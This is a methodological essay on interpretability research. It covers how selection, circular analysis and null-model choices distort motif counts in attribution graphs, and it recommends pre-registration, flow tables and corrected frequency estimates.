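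This is a good argument for choosing prompts by hand. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for a rhyming couplet, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 90% of the time, and the "rabbit" features might have gone unnoticed. But the microscope analogy also shows that the argument doesn't extend to claims about how common something is. In 1665, Robert Hooke needed only one slice of cork to show that cells existed. The claim that all plants and animals consist of cells came in the late 1830s, after botanists and zoologists had examined many kinds of tissue. The Haiku case studies can show that a mechanism exists, as Hooke's cork did for cells, but the word "often" in the list of common components is a general claim and needs more varied evidence.

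Lindsey and colleagues also ran experiments on the original model, and they tried to do so only after choosing a case. This order keeps the results from influencing which cases are chosen. Suppose researchers trace 200 prompts, choose ten graphs that clearly show a two-step route, and then suppress the middle step in each. In nine cases the model's answer changes as the graph predicts, so nine out of ten is a reasonable estimate of how often clear two-step graphs are right about the model. If the researchers had run the experiments first and shown only the cases that worked, the success rate would have been 100% by construction.

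However, the experiments give no information about the other 190 prompts. The researchers chose the ten because they showed the route, so it would appear in all ten even if it were rare elsewhere. Even if the experiments confirm the route in all ten cases, it could occur in 5% of the 200 graphs or in 80%. Experiments can remove false positives from a catalogue, but they don't change how likely each graph was to be included.

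Some of the experimental confirmation is also built into the method. When Lindsey and colleagues suppress a group of features, they hold the model's activity fixed at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer are guaranteed to match the graph. Effects after it could differ, because other mechanisms may outweigh the ones in the graph or an indirect route in the graph may not exist in the model. The researchers treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, and a reader counting confirmed motifs should do the same.

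They would also count a failure to find a dangerous mechanism in a model as only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because their method could easily have missed it. The same reasoning applies to any motif that a catalogue lacks.

### Selecting by a stated rule

Selection is easier to account for when a paper states its rule for choosing graphs. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Most of the paper tests responses and internal states on thousands of posts, but it also includes a small exploratory analysis using attribution graphs. Three small open models each answered 20 messages from people at serious risk. From these 60 responses, the researchers selected 20 with high scores for inattention, meaning that the response overlooked signs of distress or danger. Six came from Gemma-2-2B,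 seven from Llama-3.2-1B and seven from Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Goel and colleagues then summarised the features that recurred in each model's graphs. In Gemma, features for hedging and disclaimers appeared in five of the six responses. Because the selection rule is public, readers know that all six had already scored badly. Gemma gave 20 responses in total, so the features' frequency among all of them could be anywhere from 25% to 95%. The features might be just as common in Gemma's attentive responses, so the count is not evidence that hedging goes with inattention. Goel and colleagues call the graphs descriptive and do not treat them as evidence of causes.

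Two later steps also affect what recurs. The researchers traced up to ten distinctive words in each response, giving less weight to words that many responses shared, which makes stock phrases less likely to be traced. They then asked a language model to propose 12 to 30 concepts for each model and told it to favour concepts that recurred across responses, so the listed concepts will look widespread partly because of that instruction. As a check that doesn't depend on these labels, they counted the exact features that appeared in at least two responses.

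Goel and colleagues annotated their graphs with the pipeline of Patel and colleagues but relaxed its ban on grammatical groups, dissolving only those that reflect the shape of a word, such as a prefix. They kept groups for features such as negation, tense and politeness, which could matter in a supportive reply. In the resulting Gemma graph, the most prominent hub consists of grammatical and connective words. Under the original rule, much of that hub would probably have disappeared, and the graph would have had a different main motif.

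### Ninety-nine shared graphs

Public collections offer many more graphs, but their contents depend on who contributed and why. Lin (2025) announced in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that Neuronpedia users could generate and host graphs on demand. Users can also upload graphs they made elsewhere, following Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*. When Anthropic released its tracing library, it invited the community to help find "additional interesting circuits" and supplied some unanalysed graphs as inspiration. People who accept that invitation will try prompts that seem likely to produce something interesting, which helps them make discoveries but makes their graphs an unrepresentative sample.

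The largest motif count on such a collection comes from Circuit-Motifs, a community tool featured in Neuronpedia's newsletter (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Its creator ran it on 99 Neuronpedia graphs of 24 to 433 nodes, in nine categories including arithmetic, code, creative writing and safety. The write-up is an unreviewed post, which an automatic filter blocked when its creator submitted it to an online forum. The filter's decision isn't evidence against the analysis, but the numbers need more checking than those of a reviewed paper.

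The tool counts every pattern of three connected nodes and compares each count with counts from 1,000 randomly rewired copies of the same graph. The result is a Z-score,

$$Z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is the count in the real graph, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts in the copies. Feedforward loops were over-represented in all 99 graphs, with a mean Z of 25.7 and a maximum of 63.5. Two-step chains, in which A affects C only through B, were over-represented in 97%.

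All 99 graphs have more feedforward loops than expected. If they were a random sample from Neuronpedia, this would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 97% of the graphs there do too. But the creator gives no rule for how the graphs were picked from the thousands available. Some are graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public, so outsiders have only the graphs that Anthropic chose to release.

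Selection may not matter much for feedforward loops, because practically any dense graph contains many of them. It matters more when the creator compares categories. Creative prompts had the weakest enrichment of loops, but the 99 graphs average only 11 for each of the nine categories, and the prompts in one category may be longer or come from fewer people. The creator describes these differences as observations from small samples and coarse labels.

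The mean Z of 25.7 also doesn't measure how strong the pattern is, because Z-scores grow with the size of the graph. The same relative excess is easier to distinguish from chance when there are more loops to count. In this collection, the rank correlation between the loop Z-score and the number of edges was 0.86, so pruning the same graphs less would probably have raised the mean. The correlation disappeared when the creator rescaled each graph's scores so that only their relative sizes mattered.

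The check across models is much weaker than the main count. The creator traced one multi-step prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and loops dominated in all three. The similarity between the models' profiles ranged from 0.86 to 0.91, where 1 means an identical shape. One prompt can show that the pattern isn't confined to Haiku, but not how much it varies across models.

### What the random copies should preserve

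A Z-score depends as much on the random copies as on the real graph. In an attribution graph, every edge points from an earlier layer to a later one. To keep that property in the random copies, a program can replace two edges, A to B and C to D, with A to D and C to B, but only if both new edges still point forward. The swap also preserves each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. The Circuit-Motifs write-up describes copies with these properties.

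The reported scores do not fit that description. Patterns with a two-way edge, where A affects B and B affects A, were under-represented in nearly every graph, and five of them had mean Z-scores between −15 and −17. If edges can only point forward, neither the real graph nor any copy can contain a two-way edge, so $x$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are all zero and the Z-score is undefined. A score of −15 is possible only if some copies contain such patterns. The same applies to three-node cycles, which the creator reports as under-represented in 98% of graphs. At least some of the random copies must therefore have contained backward edges.

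This also affects the main result. Let $d$ be the share of node pairs with an edge. In a random graph whose edges all point forward, three nodes form a feedforward loop whenever all three pairs have an edge, which happens with probability $d^3$. In a random graph with the same number of edges but no fixed direction, the probability that a pair has a single edge in one given direction is $\frac{d}{2}(1-\frac{d}{2})$. Six of the eight ways to direct three edges form a feedforward loop, and the other two form a cycle. The ratio between the two counts is

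$$\frac{d^3}{6\left[\frac{d}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right)\right]^3} = \frac{4}{3\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right)^3}.$$

One of the write-up's examples, a graph for a harmful request that the model refuses, has 69 nodes and 876 edges, so about 37% of the pairs have an edge. If the edges fell at random but always pointed forward, the graph would have about 2,700 feedforward loops. A random graph with edges in both directions would have about 1,100. The forward graph would look heavily enriched, with about 2.5 times as many loops, only because its edges all point forward. This calculation ignores differences in how many edges each node has, so it only roughly estimates the effect. It also doesn't explain all the write-up's results, because it predicts slightly fewer two-step chains than in the random copies, while the write-up reports more.

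Biologists had a similar dispute. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, compared networks with rewired copies. They found feedforward loops over-represented in the gene networks of bacteria and yeast and in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and proposed that such patterns are basic building blocks. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues replied in a 2004 comment that the copies did not reflect an important feature of the worm, that nearby neurons are more likely to connect. They placed nodes on a grid, linked nearby ones more often, and found some of the same over-represented patterns as in the worm, although the links were not chosen to serve any function.

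Milo and colleagues answered that the artificial network did not reproduce the worm's full profile of common and rare patterns, so distance alone could not account for the result. This supports claims about the overall profile better than claims about any single pattern, because an excess of feedforward loops alone could still come from the network's spatial arrangement.

Attribution graphs have an equivalent of distance, because features on the same token can affect each other directly, while features on different tokens can affect each other only if attention moves information between the tokens. Suppose a graph covers two tokens with equally many nodes, and 70% of pairs on the same token have an edge but only 10% of pairs on different tokens do. Overall, 40% of pairs have an edge, so in random forward-only copies that ignore the tokens, about 6.4% of triples form a feedforward loop. In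 the graph itself, about 9.1% do, which is 42% more. The feedforward loop would look like a strong motif by its Z-score, but only because features on the same token are connected more often.

Every node in an attribution graph has a recorded layer and token, which gives researchers an advantage over biologists, who don't know every constraint on how a worm's neurons grow. Researchers could compare the graph with random copies that keep the direction of every edge and the number of edges between each pair of tokens. If feedforward loops were still more common in the original graph, the excess would more likely reflect how the model combines information.

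### One prompt in many papers

Some prompts appear in paper after paper. One is the Dallas question, which Lindsey and colleagues used to introduce their method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues traced a nearly identical question in Gemma-2-2B, and Patel and colleagues used the Dallas question as the worked example in their overview of the pipeline. Birardi and Paulo tested their grouping rules on it, and Arora and colleagues compared descriptions of its supernodes. Lin and colleagues illustrated the new attention nodes with "The Dallas Austin graph", and Circuit-Motifs uses the same question to show how feedforward loops link into longer chains.

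Repeated graphs of the same prompt can make two-step recall seem common. Suppose a review collects ten published graphs. Seven are for the Dallas question and show two-step recall through Texas, while the other three are each for a different prompt and don't show a two-step route. The motif appears in 70% of the graphs but in only one of the four prompts, or 25%. Neither figure measures how often the motif occurs in ordinary text, because researchers chose all four prompts.

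How much a repeated trace adds depends on what changed. Two teams that trace the same prompt in Gemma-2-2B with the same transcoder get essentially the same graph, because the calculation is deterministic. The second team may interpret or prune the graph differently, which helps test annotation but adds no new observation of the model. Repeating the trace with different transcoders shows whether the motif depends on the tool, and repeating it in a different model can show that the mechanism exists there too, at least for that prompt.

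Evidence from several models can give a false impression of agreement, because people who demonstrate a new tool want an example that works. Suppose ten teams each try the Dallas question on a different model, six of them find the Texas step, and the other four choose another example for their papers. Readers would see six successes in six attempts, and couldn't work out the true rate of 60% unless the other four teams reported their failed attempts.

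Varying the names in the question adds little independent evidence. The 100 capital-city questions that Patel and colleagues wrote use two nearly identical sentence templates, one about a state and the other about a country. If the correlation between prompts with the same template is 0.5, the whole set is equivalent to about four independent prompts.

Standard prompts are useful for checking tools because researchers already have a good idea of the answer. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes the second year of a war because researchers had already described that circuit in detail and because the task relies heavily on the MLPs, the part of the model that transcoders explain. A failure there would have made the tool hard to trust elsewhere. Among the features that help to pick a larger number, the study unexpectedly found one that promotes even numbers when the first year is odd, which seems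 to have no purpose in this task. But results on a task that suits the tool are weak evidence of how often it will find such clear structure elsewhere.

The prompts used to test annotation software overlap in the same way. The 15 human-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues used for comparison include three versions of the Michael Jordan question, in English, French and Spanish. Three others are analogies that begin with Mexico, two ask in French or Spanish which season follows spring, and two are single-digit sums. If prompts that share an idea are counted once, there are about eight, and several resemble examples that Anthropic's researchers had already used. If developers keep tuning their software to this set, it will get better at finding the motifs already in the catalogue, but not necessarily others.

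## Fixing the motif and the analysis in advance

Researchers usually notice a motif while reading graphs. If they then count it in those same graphs, the count will be too high on average, even if the graphs are a random sample and annotators can read all of them. This is because researchers notice a motif partly when it happens to turn up often in that set.

Suppose a team reads 20 graphs with 50 candidate motifs in mind, each of which truly occurs in 10% of the population. On average, a motif turns up in two of the 20. The chance that a given one turns up in five or more is

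$$P(X\ge 5)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k}\approx 0.043.$$

If the motifs occur independently, the chance that at least one of the 50 reaches five is $1-(1-0.043)^{50}$, or about 89%. The team will very probably find a motif in 25% or more of its graphs, although no motif on its list is that common in the population. The usual 95% interval for five graphs out of 20 runs from about 11% to 47%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. In 20 new graphs, the same motif would appear in two on average.

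Reading more graphs reduces this error. In 200 graphs, a motif with a true frequency of 10% would almost never reach 25%. Rare motifs remain a problem because researchers can only notice motifs that occur in the graphs they read. A motif with a true frequency of 1% has an 18% chance of appearing in at least one of 20 graphs, and if it does, its observed frequency is at least 5%.

The definition of a motif can also drift to fit the graphs. A team might start with "two-step recall through a place", widen the definition after finding a graph where the middle step is a person, then lower the threshold after finding one where the middle step is faint. Each change is reasonable, but each adds a graph to the count, and a larger sample does not fix this.

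Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping or circular analysis. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* gives the example of a treatment that leaves the average firing rate of a group of neurons unchanged. When the researchers split the neurons by how active they were beforehand, the quiet ones seem to have become more active. Much of that can be chance, since a neuron that happened to be quiet in one measurement will tend to be less quiet in the next. The mistake is often innocent. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, researchers can alternate between looking at their data and testing it for months, until they no longer know which came first. Much the same can happen to someone who browses attribution graphs for weeks.

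### Separate graphs for noticing and counting

The remedy is to find and define a motif in one set of graphs, the discovery set, and count it in another, the confirmation set. The discovery set can contain anything, including hand-picked prompts and published case studies, and the team may examine these graphs as often as they like.

The team then writes the definition down. For two-step recall, it might require a feature for something named neither in the prompt nor in the answer, such as Texas in the Dallas question. That feature must receive positive input from a feature for something in the prompt and send positive input to the answer or to features that promote it. The team also sets a counting rule for borderline cases, which covers how strong an edge has to be, whether a graph with two such routes counts once, and whether a vague feature about the American South can stand in for Texas.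 The team can test the wording on its discovery graphs, including some that lack the motif, until two readers judge the graphs the same way.

The team draws the confirmation set at random from its sampling frame only after it has fixed the motif and the analysis. These graphs have to be new in substance. Other capital-city questions in the same wording, for example, would mostly repeat the Dallas question. The people reading the graphs should not know which motif the team expects to be common. Since they can't avoid seeing the prompts, a practical way to hide this is to give them a checklist of, say, eight motifs, of which only one is under study.

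The team can use the confirmation set only once for this purpose. If the readers' verdicts show that the definition was poor, the team can rewrite it, but those graphs then become discovery graphs, and the new definition needs another sample. A team that counts ten motifs on one confirmation set should report all ten frequencies, because reporting only the highest would repeat the original error in a milder form.

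*Involuntary motor responses are elicited both by rare sounds and rare pitch* gives an example from another field. The researchers measured tiny changes in the force people exert when they hear an unexpected sound. In their first experiment, the computer's sound card left small spikes in the force signal. They used that data only to choose the processing steps and the time intervals to examine, rather than cleaning and reporting it. They then fixed the equipment, ran a second experiment, and analysed it with the steps they had already chosen.

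### What the written plan has to fix

A pre-registration is a dated plan that researchers record before they see the data it covers. For a motif count, the plan includes the motif's definition and the many other choices that can change the result.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter in circuit discovery, a related method that searches for the connections in a model that are responsible for a task. Mahale used GPT-2 small on the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence, and varied seven settings, taking every option from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the work happens and how many components it involves. Two combinations chosen at random led to different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim, from 41%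 of the combinations, placed the work in the early layers, and the next, from 28%, placed it in the late layers. Even when two combinations shared the most influential setting, the score used to evaluate a circuit, their claims differed 59% of the time.

The study covers one small model and one task, and attribution graphs involve different settings, so these percentages won't apply to motif counts. But an analyst who chose the settings after seeing the circuits could have defended either claim. A plan for a motif count therefore has to fix at least the following choices in advance.

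| Choice | Example entry | What an open choice would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Model and transcoder | Gemma-2-2B with one named transcoder set and version | Switching transcoders until the motif appears |
| Sampling frame and seed | 800 tokens from a named corpus, with the random seed | Drawing several samples and keeping the best |
| Pruning threshold | 0.8 for every graph, with a larger graph for each "absent" | Choosing the threshold that shows the motif most often |
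| Annotation | Two readers with a mixed checklist, and a third for disagreements | Settling disagreements in the motif's favour |
| Unreadable graphs | A separate outcome, with bounds on the frequency | Calling a graph unreadable because the motif is missing |
| Stopping rule | All 800 graphs, with no counting before the end | Stopping when the count happens to be high |
| Analysis | The share with its 95% interval, any weights, and the correction for reader error | Picking the denominator that gives the highest share |

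The entry specifies 800 tokens because many of the graphs are likely to be unreadable. If readers can make sense of a quarter of them, about 200 remain, and an estimate that 10% of those contain a motif has a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points. That margin doesn't account for the unreadable graphs.

The stopping rule is easy to get wrong. Suppose a motif has a true frequency of 10%, and a team checks its share after every ten graphs and stops once that share reaches 20%. At the first check alone, the team has a 26% chance of finding the motif in two or more of the ten graphs and stopping with an estimate at least twice the true frequency.

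The plan also needs a date that others can trust. Interpretability researchers often use a commit, a saved version in a code repository, but the author of a commit can set its date. A timestamp added by a public registry is stronger evidence of the date.

### When the plan changes

A pre-registration is still useful after the plan changes if the authors report what they changed, when and why. Readers most need to know whether the authors made each change before or after seeing the result it affects. Mahale recorded this, with the date, for each deviation in a file that only allows additions. One of the seven search methods in the study crashed on all 220 of its runs because of an error in the published library. Mahale did not fix the error, since the library was under test, and reported the smaller design.

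*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) handles additions in a similar way. The study looks for the source of a behaviour in Mamba-2, a language model without attention. The researchers registered their experiments and main predictions, timestamped two later additions before running them, and labelled analyses they thought of during revision as post hoc. They also repeated 102 measurements on a second collection of text. One pattern, involving new-line tokens, did not replicate there, and they now describe it as specific to the first collection. A motif noticed in one corpus could also fail to replicate in another.

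*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) includes a table that gives the status of every analysis. "Pre-registered" means that the researchers froze the thresholds before the run. Other labels cover pilots, exploratory analyses, and analyses that the researchers thought of later but wrote a reading rule for before seeing the result. The table includes disappointing outcomes. A gain of 6.4 points on a set of maths problems fell short of the registered bar of 8.25, so the entry is "unclear", and another test is "unscorable" because its sanity check failed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that the main benefit of setting a bar beforehand is that researchers can't quietly replace a claim that missed it with a weaker one. A catalogue would similarly keep an entry for a motif that the team expected in 30% of graphs and found in 4%.

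### What Anthropic fixed beforehand

Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and supernodes before running the experiments, but they did not pre-register hypotheses or run a blinded comparison. They acknowledge this when they ask whether the case studies revealed mechanisms that nobody would have guessed. They answer yes but call that answer subjective. In a blinded comparison, other researchers might have predicted the mechanism for each prompt before seeing its graph.

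The patterns in the list of commonly observed components, and the impression of how common they are, came from the same graphs. This matters a good deal for the list but little for the existence claims.

### Planning, measured by others

Planning in poems is the best example so far of a mechanism that was first described in a case study and that other researchers then tested with written criteria. Lindsey and colleagues went beyond the single couplet about the carrot and the rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line, and Haiku ended the next line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. This rate doesn't measure how often Haiku plans a rhyme on its own, and they had found planned-word features in only about half of their poems.

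Four later studies used models with public weights. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* examined five sizes of Qwen-3. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, compared 23 models from four families. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families with up to 70 billion parameters.

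| Study | Prompts | What the model must do to count as planning | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | The carrot couplet | Hold a feature for the later word whose suppression changes the next word, a word in between and the later word | None (only Gemma-2-2B tested) |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | 985 first lines on 43 topics | Change its rhyme when researchers alter the rhyme features, and write a line that leads up to the new rhyme | Larger Qwen-3 models on the first part, none clearly on the second |
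| Maar and colleagues | 1,050 first lines with ten rhyme sounds | Change its rhyme, and the words before it, after a change at the end of the first line | All 23 |
| Ma and Rui | Five pairs of first lines in the main test | Change its rhyme after a change on the new-line token | Gemma-3-27B only |

Whether a model appears to plan can depend on the test. Qwen3 models pass Maar and colleagues' test, fail Ma and Rui's, and pass half of the one in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for lines ending in one sound and lines ending in another, such as "sick" and "pain", and added it at a single token. This worked in every model when they added it at the last word of the line, but at the new-line token, where Haiku's plan is located, it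 had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Changing the state on the last word from "sick" to "pain" is close to changing the word itself, so a model that improvises and looks back for the rhyme only at the end of its line would also respond. To check for this, Maar and colleagues hid the first line, removed the last word of the second, and let the model fill the gap. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme more often than chance would produce, so the words leading up to it had prepared the rhyme to some degree. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used a stricter test. Lines written while researchers pushed the model towards a new rhyme had to make that rhyme easier to reach than the original lines did, and they made no clear difference.

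Ma and Rui studied the new-line token and found that a model can store information there without using it. In the largest model of each of three families, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from that token. But when Ma and Rui replaced the token's state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in 63% of samples at the most effective layer (95% interval 48% to 78%). Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. A count of planning based on the classifier would include all three families, but a count based on the intervention would include only Gemma.

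These studies show how easy it is to reuse some of the same data for choosing a layer and for reporting results. The 63% comes from the best of many layers, and its interval reflects the variation between five pairs of prompts but not the choice of layer. Maar and colleagues also picked the layer and position with the largest effect for each model. They calculated their steering vectors on 85 lines per rhyme sound and kept 20 others for testing, but if they chose the layer on those 20, the reported rates are slightly too high. Neither choice is likely to explain a difference between almost never and 63%, but in a closer comparison such a choice could change which model scores higher. Choosing the layer on a separate set of lines would remove that doubt.

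Nainani and colleagues came closest to measuring how often a motif occurs, using Python exercises. From a standard set, they took the first 60 that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solved. In one, which sorts pairs by their second element, features for the "1" that selects that element were already influencing a comma several tokens earlier. Their procedure labelled 13 of the 60 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unlabelled. Planning therefore accounts for 54% of the labelled tasks and 22% of all 60. If the procedure could have missed planning in any of the 36, the share among the 60 could be anywhere from 22% to 82%.

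The researchers excluded ambiguous cases from their figures, such as those where the planned word already appeared in the prompt or where suppression produced gibberish. They give their reasons, but a rule like that removes some kinds of planning more than others, because a program that reuses a word from its instructions may well plan to do so. The first 60 solved exercises are also not a random sample. The researchers tried a range of suppression strengths, which gives each group of features several chances to pass. The exclusion rule, the choice of exercises and the range of strengths all belong in a pre-registration.

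The follow-up studies support a narrower conclusion than the one a reader could reasonably have drawn from the Haiku study, that language models choose a rhyme word before starting the line. On the same prompt, Gemma-2-2B ended its line with "a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. Haiku's mechanism, with the plan on the new-line token, has so far appeared clearly in two open models. A looser mechanism, in which the end of the first line influences the words that follow, is widespread. None of the follow-up studies tested Haiku, so they don't show how often it plans. Language models wrote the couplets in the three larger sets, so the rates measured on them describe only that kind of verse. When Ma and Rui ran their classifiers on ordinary text, predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses from word frequencies.

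### Evidence from Registered Reports

Psychology has more experience with fixing analyses in advance. In a Registered Report, reviewers judge the question and the methods before the results are known, and the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 standard articles that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

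The odds of a positive result are about 24 in the standard articles and 0.8 in the Registered Reports. By the selection formula, if selection were the only difference, a positive result would have been about 30 times as likely as a negative one to reach the standard literature. Selection is probably not the only difference. Authors may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would lower the share of positive results without any change in bias. Flexible analysis can also turn a negative result into a positive one before anybody decides whether to publish it. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are a plausible factor in the gap.

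Researchers were not randomly assigned to Registered Reports or standard articles. In the doctoral thesis *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) noted that there was still relatively little evidence that Registered Reports work as intended, and set out to build a database pairing them with closely matched standard articles. Psychology also differs greatly from interpretability, where a motif count doesn't need a hypothesis that can succeed or fail. The commitment to publish is the part of the format most likely to carry over. A private plan would not stop a team from dropping a motif that turned out to be rare, whereas a journal that had accepted the count in advance would publish a result of 4% as readily as one of 30%.

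### Exploration without a plan

Many interpretability researchers would object that they can't register their work because they don't know what they are looking for. The Haiku case studies began without hypotheses by design, and a plan written beforehand would probably have listed improvisation as the expected mechanism for the rhyming poem.

This is a strong argument against registering the discovery stage, but only the counting step needs to be registered, and by then the researchers have a motif to define. Lindsey and colleagues point out that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis once someone has it. Maar and colleagues, and Ma and Rui, tested planning without training a transcoder.

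A more serious worry is that the plan may contain the wrong analysis, because the field is still working out its concepts. This happened to Mahale. The registered comparison suggested that claims based on discovered circuits were less stable than claims based on random ones, with 73% of pairs disagreeing for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones. This was because the comparison mixed circuits of different sizes. Among circuits of the same size, the order reversed, with 27% disagreeing for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. Mahale reported the registered result, explained why its direction was misleading, and gave the later analysis beside it. A team whose motif definition turns out to be clumsy can likewise publish the count under the registered definition, then test a better one on new graphs.

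The extra reading is feasible because looking for one defined motif takes less time than annotating a whole graph. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can often spot a graph's key mechanism in under ten minutes when the method works. At ten minutes each, the 200 readable graphs in a sample of 800 would take one person about 33 hours, and a second reader would double that. Sorting out the 600 unreadable graphs would add to this and could easily take longer than the counting.

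## Reporting the whole corpus and estimating the frequency

To judge a motif's frequency, readers need to know how many graphs dropped out between the sampling frame and the published figures. A team can report this in a short flow table, like the one below for an invented study of two-step recall. Each position is a place in a text where the model predicts the next token, so it supplies both a prompt and a target token.

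| Stage | Number | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in the sampling frame | 2,000,000 | |
| Sampled | 400 | The random draw left them out |
| Traced | 400 | No failures |
| Readable for this motif | 100 | Attention carried the key step in 140 graphs, error nodes hid it in 110, and 50 were too large |
| Contain the motif | 60 | 40 graphs could have shown it but didn't |
| Shown in the paper | 3 | The team picked the three clearest |

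A reader who saw only the last row would know that three graphs out of three contain the motif. The other rows show that the team found it in 60 of the 100 readable graphs, or 60 of the 400 traced ones. If the team had filtered the corpus first, the table would need a row for each filter with the number of positions removed. Patel and colleagues published most of these rows for their Wikipedia search, but for the first they say only that a few percent of positions passed.

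The team should also release a record for every sampled position. Each record would include the prompt and target token, the versions of the model and transcoder, the graph, its completeness and replacement scores before pruning, and each reader's verdict, with a reason if the verdict is "unreadable". Ameisen and colleagues already use the two scores to flag prompts on which their method does badly. If the text comes from private conversations, the team can withhold it and still release the scores and verdicts.

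Releasing the 300 unread graphs is worth the trouble because another group may be able to read them. Suppose one traces the same positions with a tool that explains attention, reads 100 more of the graphs and finds the motif in 20. Together, the two groups have now read 200 of the 400 graphs and found the motif in 80, so the worst-case bounds on its frequency narrow from 15–90% to 20–70%. The second group could not have done this with only a list of the 60 successes.

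### The diagram in clinical trials

Medical researchers have had a similar rule since 1996, when CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, first came out. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has a 30-item checklist and a flow diagram. For each group in a trial, researchers report how many participants they assigned to it, how many received the intended treatment and how many they analysed, along with any losses and exclusions and the reasons for them.

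The reason for the diagram also applies to attribution graphs. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* states that participants excluded after allocation are unlikely to be representative of everyone in the study. The same is probably true of graphs that nobody could read. The 2025 checklist also newly requires authors to explain how they handled missing data and where readers can get the anonymised data and code, and both requirements have close equivalents for attribution graphs.

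Trial researchers randomise who gets which treatment, so the comparison between groups is fair even if the volunteers are unusual and weren't drawn at random from all patients. A motif frequency has no comparison group, so the first two rows of its flow table matter more than they would in a trial. Hopewell and colleagues also say that CONSORT is not a tool for grading the quality of a trial. With a complete flow table, readers could see that a catalogue of hand-picked prompts is a convenience sample, but the table would not make the sample representative.

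There is some evidence that the guideline helps. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items. They add that this can't prove that endorsement caused the difference. Those journals may have attracted more careful authors anyway.

### Sixty graphs out of a hundred

In the invented study, the motif appears in 60% of the readable graphs. The sampling error around that figure is easy to calculate. If $\hat p$ is the observed share and $n$ the number of readable graphs, the Wilson interval is

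$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 50% to 69%. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives nearly the same answer, but it breaks down for small counts. For a motif in 2 of 40 graphs it runs from −2% to 12%, while the Wilson interval runs from 1.4% to 16.5%. Both assume independent prompts, so a sample built from templates needs its effective size in place of $n$.

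The interval of 50% to 69% applies only to readable graphs. For the whole corpus, the worst-case bounds are 15%, if none of the 300 unread graphs contain the motif, and 90%, if all of them do. Sampling error widens this range to 12% to 93%, from the lower end of the Wilson interval for 60 out of 400 to the upper end of the one for 360 out of 400. The unread graphs account for 75 of those 81 points, and chance for only about 6. If the team traced 4,000 positions instead and found the same proportions, the range would be 14% to 91%.

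The team could report the result like this: "Two-step recall appeared in 60% of readable graphs (95% interval 50% to 69%). We could read only 100 of the 400 graphs, so the motif's frequency in the whole corpus could be anywhere from 15% to 90%."

Teams can also use the simpler formula to plan how many graphs to trace. To estimate a frequency near 50%, they need about 96 readable graphs to get within 10 percentage points, 384 to get within 5, and 1,067 to get within 3. If a quarter of the graphs are readable, they have to trace four times as many.

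### Software on every graph, people on a sample

Software can label thousands of graphs quickly but makes mistakes, and people are more reliable but slow. Survey statisticians have a standard way to combine two such measurements, called two-phase or double sampling. The software labels every graph, people label a random subset, and the team uses that subset to correct the estimate for the whole corpus.

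One version of this is prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Let $f = 1$ if the software reports the motif in a graph and $m = 1$ if a person does. With $N$ graphs that only the software labelled and $n$ that both labelled, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - m_j).$$

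The first term is the software's own frequency. The second is how much the software over-reports on average, measured where people have checked it. The 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-m}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

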